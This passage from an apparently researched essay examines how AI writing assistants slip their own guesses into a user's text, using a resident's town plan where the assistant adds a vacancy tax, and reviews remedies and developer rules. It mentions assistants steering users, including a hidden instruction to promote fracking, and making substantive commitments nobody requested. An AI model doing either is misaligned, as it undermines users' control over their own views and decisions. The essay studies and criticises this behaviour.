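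The evidence for offering alternatives is mixed, and none of the studies here tested it with several complete plans. The closest test is in *Partnering with Generative AI* (the suggestions row in the table), where the model offered three alternatives to a person's idea, then three ways to develop it, and the person did the rewriting. Their ideas were not reliably better than those of people without a model, and they did not reliably feel more ownership than people whose ideas the model rewrote. In a coded sample, most people added only minor details or nothing. The suggestions narrowed the range of ideas in the first experiment but preserved it in the second, perhaps because people in the second were designing a product and had to think about a real need.

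The alternatives may also be too similar. According to *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026), AI-generated product ideas resemble one another more than human ones do, though newer models mostly have less of this problem and better prompts reduce it. Generating more ideas also helps. Coverage of the human ideas was still growing at 1,000 generated ideas, but that is more plans than a resident would want to read, and the models had persistent trouble reaching some kinds of idea.

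Three plans also take three times as long to read as one, and if all three include grants for local founders, the resident may conclude that any sensible plan must have them. The resident could save time by asking for alternatives to only one or two important claims, and could get at least one alternative from a shopkeeper or another town.

### Showing what the assistant added

The assistant could also write a single plan and add a list of its guesses, which would take less than a minute to read. For the empty shops, it could list the tax first and note that owners who can't find tenants would also have to pay it. It would then list the leases, the grants and its other additions, and end by stating that only the first two claims came from the resident.

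None of the experiments here tested such a list, but there is reason to expect it to work better than a general warning, because it appears with the text and identifies exactly what to check. Williams-Ceci and colleagues wonder whether an intervention must come "in the moment", as this list would, to have any effect.

The evidence is better for making people respond to each addition. In a randomized experiment, *Think Before You Accept* (2026) required students to justify their decisions about an AI's suggested revisions to their academic writing. They became more selective and better at telling sound suggestions from flawed ones. However, some wrote superficial justifications, and others didn't know enough about the subject to judge. The resident could write one sentence in favour of each claim before keeping it, but would have to give a reason they believe. This would be tedious for ten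 claims but manageable for the three that matter most.

A list of assumptions also depends on the assistant recognizing its own guesses. The assistant could easily list the six months but omit the assumption that the council should be in charge at all. Answering a few questions made Zheng and colleagues' participants read less carefully, and a tidy list of assumptions might similarly make users less likely to look for the ones it leaves out.

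Authorship marks record where text came from. Zindulka and colleagues describe a writing tool called HaLLMark, which keeps a history of the writer's prompts and the AI's contributions. Its designers were concerned with accountability, ownership and outside policies on AI use. Zindulka and colleagues add memory as a reason, because a week later their participants often couldn't say which ideas were their own and which were the AI's. Such a record takes the writer almost no effort, but it can't undo a change in what they believe.

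To help with memory, though, the marks have to show who contributed each idea as well as who wrote each word. If the resident rewrites the assistant's "grants for local founders" as a story about a baker, a tool that colours the assistant's words would show the whole story as the resident's. People in the memory experiment made the most mistakes in this kind of case.

*Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) tried live indicators of how closely a writer's text resembled the AI's. People used them to monitor how much they were reusing and decide when to paraphrase. Paraphrasing would make the resident's argument for the vacancy tax look more like their own without giving them any more reason to believe it. The paper also found that people's writing ended up closer to the AI's when they received a complete answer than when they received an outline, so asking for an outline may be the simpler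 remedy.

*Who Owns the Text?* (2026) recommends showing the source of a suggestion when the writer decides whether to accept it. Its experiment with 176 people instead tested adapting the AI's suggestions to each writer's style. This raised writers' sense of ownership by about 0.43 points on a 7-point scale, but it also raised the share of AI text in their writing by 5 percentage points. An assistant's additions could be harder to notice if they sound more like the resident.

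### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* and Anthropic's constitution for Claude both let an assistant make a reasonable guess at what a vague request means, though the constitution tells Claude to ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous.

The constitution says Claude should offer balanced perspectives, be wary of promoting its own views, and encourage people to reason for themselves. It treats influence that Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing as a sign that something has gone wrong. The *Model Spec* forbids an assistant to steer users in pursuit of its own agenda, including by emphasizing points selectively or leaving out viewpoints.

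These rules would catch a hidden instruction to promote fracking. They fit the vacancy tax less well, because nobody was trying to persuade the resident of anything. The assistant filled a gap in the plan with a common proposal, and it would have no reason to hide that if asked. The rules about ambiguity are more useful here, because they apply to guesses that serve no agenda. But published rules describe what companies want from their models, and the models Zhang and colleagues tested rarely asked for clarification, even on the vaguest requests.

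### When to let the assistant decide

All these remedies are for users who want a larger share of the work, and often users don't. Someone disputing a phone bill may just want a letter that gets the money back. The constitution accepts this kind of reliance if the person would endorse it on reflection, and notes that people who ask for code don't always want to learn to write it.

Holding back can also produce worse results. In Zhi and colleagues' experiment, people who had only ten minutes and had to wait for the chatbot wrote the weakest essays. The rewritten ideas in *Partnering with Generative AI* had the highest average quality and took the least effort. In *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, ideas from AI were seven times more likely to rank in the top tenth for how willing people were to buy the product. A resident who mainly wants the shops filled could reasonably prefer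 a better plan to a more personal one. For people who struggle to put their thoughts into writing, a remedy that makes the text less clear may do more harm than the distortion it removes.

An assistant should still challenge a user's opinion when it rests on a factual mistake. Suppose the resident objects to the tax only because they believe that every owner has tried hard to find a tenant, but the council's records show that half have never advertised. The assistant should tell the resident what the records show. The resident may then change their mind for a good reason, and the assistant's design should not prevent that.

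People delegate whole tasks, but a plan mixes details they don't care about with commitments they do. A resident who says "just write it" has handed over the choice of artists and the order of the proposals, but probably not the decision to tax their neighbours. The assistant can respect both the request and its limits by writing the whole plan without asking questions and putting a note at the top: "This includes a tax on shops that stay empty for more than a year. You can delete point 10 if you don't want it."
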